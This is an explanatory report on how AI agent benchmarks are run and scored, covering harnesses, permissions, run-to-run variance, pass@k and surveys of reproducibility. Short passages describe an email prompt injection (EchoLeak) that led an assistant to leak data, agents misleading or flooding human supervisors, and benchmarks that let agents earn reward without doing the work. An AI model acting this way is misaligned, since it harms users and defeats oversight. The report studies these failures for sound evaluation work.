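# Reproducibility and Evaluation Methodology for AI Agent Systems

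## What is an agent system, and what does its benchmark score measure?

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it use tools and work on a task over many steps. While a chatbot answers questions with text, an agent can also search files, run programs, browse websites or change a database, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Developers and researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a method for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The score is usually the share of tasks the agent completed. Companies use these scores to choose products, and researchers use them to judge whether a new technique works.

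An agent's benchmark score is harder to interpret than an exam mark because it depends on the model, the software around the model, the machine that ran them both, and the tests that decided the outcome. Research on agent evaluation examines how much each of these contributes to the score and whether another laboratory could reproduce it.

### The agent loop

A language model turns text into text. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model keeps no memory between calls and stops after answering. Everything else comes from a program around the model, which sends it descriptions of the task and the available tools, reads its reply, carries out the requested action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This cycle, also described in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues,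 2026), repeats until the model declares the task finished or the run reaches a limit on time, steps or money.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works this way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". Without being told which steps to take, the model might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

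*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, defines the loop formally. At step t, a procedure C builds the context c_t, which is all the text the model sees. The model m produces a response drawn from a probability distribution π_m(· | c_t), which depends only on that context. A procedure U executes the requested action, collects the observation o_t and updates the stored state, such as the history, the files and the remaining budget. A procedure T decides whether to stop. The surrounding software is the triple h = (C, U, T), and the agent is the pair (m, h). The score of a run is a function of its whole record τ, written Y = R(τ), with a value between 0 and 1. Under this definition, changing C, U or T produces a different agent even if m stays the same.

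### The parts and their names

The *harness* is the program around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tool calls, manages memory and enforces permissions. An *agent system* is a particular model in a particular harness with particular settings. The *environment* is everything the system acts on during a task, and the *grader* is the tests, rules or judging model that determines whether the task succeeded. A separate program, the *evaluation runner*, hands out the tasks and collects the results.

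*Permission settings* are the part of the harness that fixes what the agent may read, change, run or send, and which actions need approval. They matter because the harness can refuse to act on a model's reply, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls "a request, not a decision." *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components and separates permissions from the sandbox, the technical barrier that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Either can fail while the other is working, since an agent in an intact sandbox can still delete work it had no authority to delete, and approval rules cannot stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

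Authors use these terms differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "scaffold" as a synonym for "harness". Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the handling of context, and "harness" for the code that executes the loop. Gertler and colleagues reject that split because a running harness keeps rebuilding the prompt and the tool list. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects results, reports some scores for "model-agent combinations", where "agent" means a product such as Claude Code without its model. "Harness" also has an older sense, which De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces from the test harness of software engineering to the programs that run benchmarks. In this sense, "the SWE-bench harness" contains no agent. This report uses the terms as given in the left-hand column below.

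| Term used here | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| model | LLM, backbone, policy core |
| harness | scaffold, agent harness, agent, agent tool |
| agent system | agent, model-scaffold pair, model-agent combination |
| evaluation runner | evaluation harness, benchmark harness |
| grader | verifier, oracle, test suite |
| run | trial, attempt, rollout |
| trajectory (the full record of a run) | transcript, trace, rollout |

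### One task from prompt to grade

An invented task illustrates these parts. A function in a small Python library counts the working days between two dates. A user reported that it returned one day too many when the period ended on a public holiday. The maintainers fixed the bug long ago, and a benchmark's builders have collected the user's report, the code from before the fix, and the maintainers' tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks of this kind from real Python projects. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it because they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been exposed to in training. Two laboratories, A and B, set out to test the same model on the working-days task.

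The evaluation runner starts a container, an isolated environment holding the old code, and passes the user's report to the harness, which writes the prompt. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one such prompt. It gives the model the report, the repository, the available tools and a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and it instructs the model not to modify the tests. The prompt includes this instruction because the project's own tests will grade the result, and a model that reorganised the code and changed the tests to match could produce sound work and still fail. If A's prompt includes the instruction and B's does not, the two laboratories have set the model different tasks.

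Evaluators who name the same model may not be calling quite the same one. One name can cover several dated versions, and companies that host open models serve them differently. When Epoch AI compared hosts, some returned truncated replies, and one host never received the evaluators' setting for how much the model should reason.

In its first reply, the model asks to search the code for the word "holiday". In A's harness, it can only run shell commands. B's harness also offers an editor that checks every change for syntax errors. Such choices matter a good deal. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

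Next the model issues a command to install a missing package that it needs to run the library's tests. Laboratory A allows any command inside the container. Laboratory B has kept a setting meant for office use, like Claude Code's Manual mode, in which the harness requires a person's approval before editing a file or running a shell command. B's staff approve edits in advance but forget to approve commands, and nobody is at the machine at night to do so, so the model changes the function but cannot test the change.

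At A, the tests show that the first repair miscounts periods that span two years, and the model corrects this after forty minutes, but B stops every run after thirty minutes. Some benchmark builders try to keep time limits from affecting the score. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, allows eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely or never reach the limit.

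The last step is grading, which OpenAI described when it introduced SWE-bench Verified as using two sets of tests that the agent never sees. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the maintainers' repair is in place. In this example, one of them would count the days in a period that ends on a holiday. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the repair, and they catch an edit that breaks something else. If B has downloaded a later release of the benchmark, in which the builders relaxed an over-strict test, the same edit can fail at A and pass at B. Terminal-Bench's release numbers show how such changes affect earlier results: a new first digit means that evaluators must run their agents again, a new second digit means that they need only regrade existing runs, and a new third digit means that old results stand.

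The share of tasks solved estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. (Two related measures, pass@k and pass^k, concern several attempts at the same task.) Most researchers estimate pass@1 by running the agent once per task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). A and B would each publish one percentage next to the model's name.

### How an agent's score differs from a chatbot's

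Fixed questions leave less room for such differences. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions, and an evaluator has little to decide beyond the wording of the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Epoch AI varied both for one open model. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch AI could not distinguish this spread from chance. With so few questions, the test could have missed a modest effect, but it found none as large as the harness effects.

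Part of the reason is that an agent's actions change its environment. An agent that installs a package or edits a file must then work with the result, on a machine that may not have enough resources, whereas answering a multiple-choice question doesn't change the next question. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the model, harness and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks constant and varied only the containers' memory and processor limits. The score was 6 percentage points higher with the most generous limits than with the strictest. Small increases in the limits mainly stopped containers from crashing, with no clear gain in the score. Larger increases let the agent succeed with approaches that had been impossible, such as installing heavy software packages. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.54 percentage points.

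Early differences between runs also compound. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same model in the same harness twice on a task from Django, a widely used web framework, with the temperature set to 0, which should in theory remove chance. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, the model then planned to search for a particular class, searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and ended with new code in the wrong place and a syntax error. In the other, it planned to check the source code, searched a whole directory, and solved the task. They picked this pair as an illustration, but across their data the first difference between two runs usually fell within the first 1% of the trajectory.

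The harness also controls what the model sees. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. In the working-days task, the lost instruction could be the one about leaving the tests alone. The information the user supplies also matters. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents four scientific tasks that required finding and operating a specialist model. They tested every combination of settings for the information in the prompt, the time allowed, the size of the agent's own model and two other factors. The information in the prompt had the largest effect. All three of their models came from one family, so the ranking of these factors might change if the models differed more.

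A benchmark score therefore belongs to an agent system, under a given environment and grader. Epoch AI recommends running models in one standard harness to compare them, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do. But a common harness does not isolate the model. Developers train models with particular harnesses, as Gertler and colleagues point out, and a harness can suit one model and hamper another. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each system on the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark ten times and averaged the results. In their own minimal harness, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks, about twice the 31.4% that DeepSWE-preview solved. In R2E-Gym, the harness used to train DeepSWE-preview, the two models scored nearly the same, at 34.9% and 34.4%.

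### Repeatability, reproducibility and portability

*Repeatability* means that the same team gets the same result by running the same setup again. *Reproducibility* means that another team gets it from the published materials. Both definitions follow the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose *Artifact Review and Badging* also defines *replicability*, a stricter standard in which another team gets the same result with materials it built entirely independently. Older papers may use reproducibility and replicability the other way round, because ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions. An agent system, or one of its parts, has *portability* if it works equally well with another model, harness or operating system.

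ACM's fuller definition requires obtaining a measurement "with stated precision", and for an agent that measurement is a success rate, so "the same result" cannot mean the same trajectory. Suppose that laboratory A's system repairs the working-days function in 90 of 100 runs, and in 91 of 100 the following week. The result is repeatable. If A publishes the model's name and the score but omits the time limit and the permission settings, laboratory B may follow the paper and succeed in only 50 of 100 runs, so the result is not reproducible from what A released. Once A releases the harness, the container and every setting, B succeeds in 89 runs, and the result is reproducible. B then moves the model and the prompt into its own harness, where the editing tool expects line numbers instead of quoted text, and succeeds in only 60 runs. The combination of model and prompt is therefore not portable.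 Conversely, a system that repairs the function in about half of its runs in every harness is portable, but a laboratory that reports the bug as solved after one successful run has about a 50% chance of failing to repeat that result when it runs the system again the next day.

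## Which weaknesses do surveys of agent systems report?

The two laboratories' difficulties with the working-days task are common, judging by the surveys of agent research that appeared in 2026. These surveys cover agent systems in general, command-line agents, agents in chemistry, agent security, and the reusable procedures called skills. They describe four weaknesses: agents and their components often don't work when moved to another platform, other teams often cannot reproduce published results, benchmarks can mismeasure success, and systems differ in what an agent may do and whom it trusts. The evidence is uneven. Some surveys counted licences, classified benchmarks or tested harnesses, while others listed the problems as open challenges without measuring them.

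### What the surveys cover and how their authors chose papers

In *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 research works on agents that work mainly by issuing commands and reading the text output. The works date from 2022 to August 2026, and 112 are from 2026. They searched databases by keyword, followed references forwards and backwards, and screened each candidate with five questions, such as whether a command's output shapes what the agent does next. They kept no full count of the initial candidates, so readers cannot tell how many they rejected.

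In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (September 2026), Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues survey attacks on agents. They selected 66 studies from sources including Scopus, Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library, then analyzed in more depth 22 whose authors had carried out a concrete attack and released at least one artifact, such as code, attack prompts, a dataset or evaluation scripts. They also examined 11 security benchmarks.

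*Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (Dral, Nawaz and Ullah, 2026) catalogues 61 agent systems in computational chemistry that set up, run and interpret simulations of molecules and materials. Four appeared in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 40 in 2026 up to 8 August. The search began with preprint listings and the reference lists of three earlier surveys, and colleagues suggested further systems. The catalogue grew from 37 systems to 61 during the writing, mostly through existing papers that the search had missed, so Dral, Nawaz and Ullah call the total a lower bound.

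Two surveys concern skills. A skill is a reusable procedure stored outside the model, such as a page of instructions or a script, which the agent loads when a task calls for it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviewed 124 papers from before June 2026 on skill collections that change as agents gain experience. Li found that the papers used the word "skill" for at least six different things. Li also graded the evidence for general claims from A to D. An A requires several controlled ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed), or one ablation with independent support. A D means only that several systems share the same design. A month later, *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) followed skills through nine stages, from discovery to security.

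Three other surveys are broader. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, January 2026) covers agent architectures, including planning, memory and tool use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, May 2026) covers safety, robustness, privacy and security, and describes its lists of risks and remedies as illustrative, not exhaustive. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, May 2026) covers agents that reason and act by writing programs. The abstracts of these three surveys and of the one by Badhe and colleagues do not give the number of papers reviewed.

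### Portability

Authors mean different things when they call a skill portable. Badhe and colleagues describe a skill as a self-contained package that developers can write and update without changing the model or the harness. Li judges portability by whether a different model can use the skill. In a comparison of methods, Li rates skills written as plain instructions as fully portable and skills stored in a model's weights as not portable. Li rates skills written as programs as partly portable, because the new model must be able to call the same software to execute them.

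Li based these marks on the form of the skill. They show whether another model can load a skill, but only experiments can show whether the skill helps that model as much. One reason for doubt is that the routines agents need depend on tools, interfaces and an organisation's own conventions, all of which change quickly. Badhe and colleagues make this point to argue for keeping procedures outside the model, where developers can revise them easily, but the same dependence could make a skill written for one company's tools useless at another.

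Dral and colleagues expect chemistry's specialised systems to become skills for general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code. They write that an expert who repackages a system as a skill makes it callable from any such agent. They do not test how well the repackaged system works, and they suspect that some skills do harm by steering the agent towards an unsuitable workflow. They propose comparing each specialised system with a coding agent that has no chemistry skills, giving both the same tasks, model, software and budget.

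Bin and colleagues provide the clearest measurement among these surveys. They ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4 in three harnesses, using the same 80 tasks from Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, which covers several programming languages, and the same 300 from SWE-bench Lite. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Harness | Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, Flash | Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, Pro | SWE-bench Lite, Flash | SWE-bench Lite, Pro |
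|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 58.75% | 56.25% | 55.67% | 55.67% |
| SWE-agent | 76.25% | 77.50% | 58.67% | 58.33% |
| OpenHands | 68.75% | 67.50% | 51.67% | 51.67% |

Moving the Pro model from SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent lowered its score by 21 percentage points on the first benchmark and by under 3 on the second. OpenHands did better than mini-SWE-agent on the first benchmark and worse on the second, so the choice between them depends on the benchmark. Swapping one model for the other never changed a score by more than 2.5 points.

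The test ran each system on each task only once, although repeated runs of the same system can end differently. Only four of the twelve pairwise differences between harnesses remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two models are also closely related, so the small gap between them does not show that the choice of model generally matters less than the choice of harness.

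Results from one field may also not carry over to another. Most training and test tasks for command-line agents come from software repositories, which have convenient automatic tests. Bin and colleagues conclude that current results cannot show whether an agent has learned to work at a command line or only to repair repositories.

### Reproducibility

Xu says results are hard to reproduce because the model's wording varies randomly and tools fail or change. Xu proposes standard protocols and complete records of runs. In this passage, Xu cites three earlier works but doesn't measure how often reproduction fails.

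Dral and colleagues found a stated licence for 34 of their 61 systems. Seven of the other 27 are open repositories whose code anyone can read but nobody has clear permission to reuse. Only five systems let a visitor try them online without installing anything. Dral and colleagues also report, without giving numbers, that "most" systems come without tests and that "several" cannot run as published because of a missing module, a disabled starting point or a file path that exists only on the author's computer. They read papers instead of running the systems, so they cannot report how many would have worked.

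Baek and colleagues included an attack study in the security taxonomy only if it had public artifacts. All 22 included studies released attack prompts or similar material, and 20 released code. Baek and colleagues did not re-run any of them, and they warn that a release may be incomplete and may depend on proprietary models or outside services that change. Their figures therefore don't measure how often security researchers share materials or how often those materials work. Estimating these rates would require auditing a wider sample of papers, including those that released nothing.

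A repository alone does not make an agent's results reproducible, because the same model with the same prompt can follow a different trajectory if its memory, a tool's reply or another agent's message has changed. Baek and colleagues therefore ask researchers to record the permissions, initial memory, environment state and tool versions, along with the usual model and prompts. Li treats a changing skill collection as part of the agent's state. If an agent revises its skills during an evaluation, a team that later starts from the revised collection is evaluating a different system.

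Even careful records are hard to compare. Bin and colleagues found no common format for commands, results, retries and human interventions. Qi and colleagues list versioned logs as a basic part of an agent system, partly so that others can reproduce its behaviour.

### Evaluation design

Security researchers often report an attack success rate, but they do not agree on what counts as success. Baek and colleagues found that "success" could mean anything from a forbidden sentence in the model's reply to a real change in an outside system. They propose separating three outcomes: a change in the model's response, a change in the agent's plan or action, and a verifiable harmful change.

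Two of their examples seem to conflict if readers ignore such differences. In one study, attackers intercepted messages between agents, and agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable. In another, researchers measured how much private information leaked from one agent to another, and chains were among the safer arrangements. The studies gave the attacker different powers and measured different harms, so neither supports a general statement about whether chains are secure.

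Bin and colleagues sorted benchmarks for command-line agents into 11 groups and asked which of seven abilities each group reveals. Most show how well an agent writes commands and reads the results. Few show directly whether it can recover from a failure, because the final score doesn't record the steps in between. In one run, an agent damaged a system library so badly that the command line stopped working and the official grader could not start. The run scored zero, the same as a run in which an agent gave up. Bin and colleagues also cite an audit of five benchmarks, in which 16% of tasks let an agent earn the reward without doing the work.

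Dral and colleagues, who are chemists, want graders to check separately whether the agent chose a valid method, whether it carried out the calculation correctly, and whether its conclusions follow from the results. This is partly because success rates drop on harder tasks. Their first system, Aitomia, succeeded in 99.6% of single calculations, but in 70.9% and 45.6% of tasks at two higher levels of autonomy. Open-ended work is also difficult to judge. They describe a test in which an agent carried out calculations that referees had requested for five published papers. One judging model scored the agent's reports above the original authors' calculations, and a second scored them below.

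They propose having agents reproduce published studies as a standard test. They argue that it does not matter if the model saw the published answer in training, because graders assess the calculation. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model that remembers the answer can also choose the method and settings most likely to produce it.

Li declines to rank systems across papers unless the systems share a harness, because the model, tools, context budget and evaluator often change together. In one benchmark Li discusses, agents often used their stored skills but gained little from them. Fu and colleagues likewise list evaluation beyond final task success as an open problem.

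### Permissions and trust

A harness's permission settings depend on a *trust model*, the assumptions about which users, tools, files and messages the agent may rely on. Qi and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since repaired. An attacker could send a specially written email that led the assistant to expose private data, without the user clicking anything. The assistant had legitimate access to both the email and the data. Qi and colleagues recommend *least privilege*, giving each tool only the access it needs for its job.

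Badhe and colleagues turn a similar idea into a formal rule. If T_s is the set of tools that skill s declares, and T_permitted is the set that the current context allows, the skill may activate only if T_s ⊆ T_permitted. The rule stops a skill from bringing in a forbidden tool but not from misusing an allowed one, and an agent with permission to run any shell command can do a lot of damage with that tool alone. Badhe and colleagues rate skills as only partly verifiable before use, whereas a program can check an ordinary tool call against a fixed format.

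Benchmarks rarely test whether agents respect their permissions. In nine of the 11 benchmark groups that Bin and colleagues classified, an evaluator could observe little or nothing about this. Only one group, the safety benchmarks BashArena and ClawSafety, targets it directly.

Safety is also hard to measure. Bin and colleagues wrote rules that flag potentially dangerous commands, such as those that delete files or handle passwords. In one task, the rules flagged 25.9% of the agent's commands. The user had asked the agent to find and remove secret access keys from a repository, so the task required searching for secrets, and the agent passed. An evaluator who counts flags without knowing what the user authorised would penalise a correct run.

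Asking a person to approve risky actions may help less than it seems. Baek and colleagues observe that an agent can flood its supervisor with requests or give misleading reasons for an action, and that an attacker can deceive the supervisor directly. Among their 22 studies, they found less research on human oversight than on malicious prompts.

### The surveys side by side

In the table, "silent" means that the survey does not address the point anywhere. "Not in abstract" means only that the survey does not list the point among its main findings. Entries with numbers are based on a count or a test.

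| Survey (2026) | Portability | Reproducibility | Evaluation design | Permissions and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, January | not in abstract | chance and changing tools | hidden costs, changing environments | tool actions need safeguards |
| Qi and colleagues, May | not in abstract | versioned logs | steps as well as outcomes | least privilege |
| Fu and colleagues, May | not in abstract | not in abstract | final success is not enough | human oversight unsolved |
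| Li, July | depends on the form of the skill | skill collections change | benchmarks omit those changes | skill files can carry attacks |
| Badhe and colleagues, August | calls skills portable | not in abstract | benchmarks lack realism | skills limited to permitted tools |
| Bin and colleagues, August | up to 21 points between harnesses | no common log format | 11 benchmark groups classified | little visible in 9 of 11 groups |
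| Dral and colleagues, August | proposes a comparison | 34 of 61 systems state a licence | check method and calculation | silent |
| Baek and colleagues, September | unclear which findings hold for other architectures | 22 studies with artifacts, none re-run | "attack success" has many meanings | human approval can fail |

Bin and colleagues end with four research priorities that largely match the columns. They want researchers to test whether agents' abilities transfer between fields, and to combine fresh tasks with records that others can replay. They also want evaluators to judge success and respect for permissions together, and to vary the model and the harness separately. They base the first three priorities on the literature, and the fourth also on their own harness test.

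### How far the surveys count as independent evidence

Some of the eight surveys cite the same work, so their mentions of related problems do not count as eight separate confirmations. Li's survey and the one by Badhe and colleagues discuss several of the same skill systems, including Voyager, SkillOpt and SKILL0. The surveys of command-line agents and of security both cite ReAct, Toolformer and AgentHarm. ReAct and Toolformer describe ways of building agents and are not evidence of any weakness, but AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Li's survey and the one by Bin and colleagues both use ClawSafety to support their discussion of permissions. Counting each citation as a new finding would therefore count some evidence on safety twice.

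The same caution applies within the security taxonomy. Ten of its 11 benchmarks are associated with studies already among the 22. Baek and colleagues say that the two sets are not independent samples and that the findings describe the selected studies, not the whole field. Sixteen of the 22 studies tested a single agent, and seven evaluated a defence. Those figures are not evidence that researchers neglect groups of agents or defences, because the sample excluded studies without a public artifact.

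Dral and colleagues collected their licence figures from the chemistry systems themselves, not from another survey. The figures are hard to check because the published table gives each system's tasks and architecture but not its licence, and the team did not release its underlying records, which quote copyrighted papers at length. The team also built two of the 61 systems, and Dral holds equity in the company that develops one of them. That system and other AI agents helped compile the survey, and the team says it verified every step. The financial interest has little bearing on the licence count but matters more for the survey's forecast that experts will package chemistry knowledge as skills for coding agents.

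Together, the surveys provide good evidence that all four weaknesses exist, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. The licence count comes closest to a field-wide rate, but it covers only one branch of chemistry. The best evidence on portability is a single test on repository repair. None of the counts shows how often another team can reproduce an agent's published score, because the researchers who counted licences and artifacts did not try to reproduce the results.

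### How the weaknesses feed one another

Extending the invented working-days example shows why researchers cannot easily deal with these weaknesses one at a time. Laboratory A publishes a skill for repairing date functions. The skill includes a script that downloads a current list of public holidays from one website, which A's harness allows agents to reach. With the skill, A's system solves 80 of 100 date tasks.

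Laboratory C installs the same files in its own harness, which blocks all network access, and solves only 55 because the script cannot download the list. C's benchmark records only whether the final tests passed, so its researchers cannot see the failed download in the score, and they suspect that the skill works only in A's harness. They could find the cause by comparing the two harnesses' network settings, but A's paper does not mention its own.

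C's researchers then remove all restrictions on network access, and the score rises to 85. In some of the new successes, the agent copied the maintainers' repair from the project's public website. A copied repair passes the tests just as one the agent devised itself would. A company comparing the published scores of 85 and 80 would choose C's system, even if A's is better at repairing a function that nobody has fixed before.

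## How much does a score change when the same agent is run again?

Part of the difference between laboratory A's score of 80 and laboratory C's score of 85 could be chance, since either laboratory might have scored a few points higher or lower if it had run the same agent again. To measure this variation, Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve agent systems ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

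### Twelve systems, ten runs each

The twelve systems combine three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. One harness is nano-agent, the team's own minimal one, and the other is R2E-Gym. The team ran each model at temperature 0 and at its recommended temperature, which ranged from 0.2 for Devstral-2 to 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview. The gap between the highest and lowest of a system's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

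The table shows each system's average score, with the standard deviation in brackets. The standard deviation measures how far a run typically falls from the average, and about two-thirds of runs land within one standard deviation of it.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
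| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Papers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points, but Bjarnason and colleagues warn that an improvement of this size between two single runs may be noise. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs, though ten runs are too few to show that it increases the variation. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to make a score repeatable may therefore measure a much weaker system and still get a different score next time.

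These three models are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and a system that solves nearly every task has less room to vary. If the outcomes of different tasks are independent, a system that averages 95% on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of at most about 1 point. Newer models' scores still vary on harder benchmarks. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make whole applications run more efficiently, reports three rounds with eight recent agents, whose scores had standard deviations from 0.6 to 3.9 points.

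The ranking in those rounds was steadier than the scores. Hy4-Preview came first, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second and Hy3 last in every round, but agents with similar scores swapped places. Grok 4.6 led GLM-5.3-Flash by 2.1 points in the first round and 3.8 in the second, then trailed it by 4.1 in the third. One round would have been enough to identify the best and worst of these agents but not to put the middle ones in order.

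### Why temperature 0 does not make an agent deterministic

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one, so the text would be the same on every run if the probabilities were the same. They differ slightly because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

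A model's processor adds up many numbers for every token, in an order that affects rounding and depends on how it divides the work. Servers also process several users' requests together in batches, so the order can change with how busy the server is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding, batch size and how the processor schedules work among the reasons that outputs differ at temperature 0. Many evaluators can't choose that setting anyway, because providers of reasoning models often don't let users change the temperature.

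When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from a different text, so all later probabilities change too. Lowering the temperature from the recommended setting to 0 moved the median position of the first difference between two runs from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B.

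A different word in an agent's trajectory can lead to a different command and a different outcome, as in the pair of Django runs described earlier, whereas in a chatbot's answer it often leaves the meaning unchanged. The environment also varies between runs. A test suite that takes 29 minutes on a quiet machine may exceed laboratory B's 30-minute limit on a busy one, and a website may return different search results. Wiedmann and colleagues found that 42% of their configurations finished in some runs but not in others.

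An agent can score about the same on every run while behaving differently each time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed test suite gives the same mark to very different trajectories if they all end in working code. In that case, nearly identical scores show that the grader is stable but reveal little about the agent.

### Which tasks change

A score moves between runs only because of tasks that the system sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Let p_i be the chance of solving task i, and N the number of tasks. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) is

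Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / N².

A task that the system always solves or always fails adds nothing to this sum, and a task it solves half the time adds the most. On a 500-task benchmark, 225 tasks solved half the time would produce a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as would a larger number of tasks with less even odds. The total can therefore move by only a point or two between runs even when results are unstable on almost half the tasks.

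*AgentLens* (2026) ran one system five times on a coding-agent benchmark of 32 test cases. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, but individual cases varied more: 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 gave mixed results. The mixed cases are half of the total, although *AgentLens* calls them a small set. The system used GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it was likely to expose such variation, so a stronger or weaker model might have had fewer mixed results.

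An agent is especially likely to pass a long task on some runs and fail it on others. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 106 office tasks that usually involve several web applications and more than 100 steps. It divides each task into checkpoints, such as a correctly dated bill, and counts the task as solved only if every checkpoint passes. If an agent has a 0.95 probability of passing each of 12 checkpoints, independently of the others, its probability of passing all 12 is 0.95¹², or about 0.54. An agent that is highly reliable at every checkpoint can therefore have nearly even odds of solving the whole task, and results vary most from run to run when the odds are even.

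### pass@k and pass^k

An agent with an average success rate of 60% might solve the same 60% of tasks every time and always fail the rest, or it might have a 60% chance of solving each task. Two measures based on repeated attempts distinguish these cases. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k. In the first case, both are 60% for any k. In the second, pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and pass^3 is 0.6³, or 21.6%.

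In practice, evaluators don't know the true chance of success. They run a task n times, observe c successes, and calculate how often a random selection of k of those runs would contain at least one success, or only successes. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose laboratory A's system repairs the working-days function in 6 of 10 runs. Then pass@1 is 6/10, or 0.60. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three runs fail in 4 of them, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 0.967. All three succeed in 20 of them, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 0.167. These numbers differ a little from the second system's 93.6% and 21.6% because that system's true chance of success was known to be 60%, whereas here the chance is estimated from ten runs. Putting 0.60 into the formulas for a known chance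 would give estimates that are wrong on average. A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average over its tasks.

The right measure depends on how the system is used. If a programmer has a good test for the finished repair, pass@k is relevant because the system can try several times and the programmer can keep an attempt that passes. When the system answers customers unattended, every attempt counts, so pass^k is the better guide. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both along with pass@1. In their data, the largest gain from extra attempts was 24.9 points. Devstral-2, run in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, solved 35% of the tasks in a single attempt (pass@1) and about 60% at least once in five attempts (pass@5).

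Shi and colleagues found a smaller gain of roughly 8 points when they gave four models three attempts instead of one. This gain is based on the best partial score on each task, so it does not measure how many more tasks the models completed. The best model completed only 3.8% of the tasks in the main test.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two systems each have a run-to-run standard deviation σ of 1.5 points, the median in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues. If evaluators run each system n times and compare the average scores, the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n) from chance alone. The observed difference is statistically significant at the usual 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 times that amount. This threshold is about 4.2 points with one run each (1.96 × 1.5 × √2) and about 1.9 points with five runs each.

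A true difference exactly as large as the threshold would be missed half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below it in half of all comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore calculate how many runs are needed to detect a true difference Δ in 80% of comparisons:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)².

The table applies both calculations to a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

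| Runs per system | Observed difference that stands out | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 3 | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
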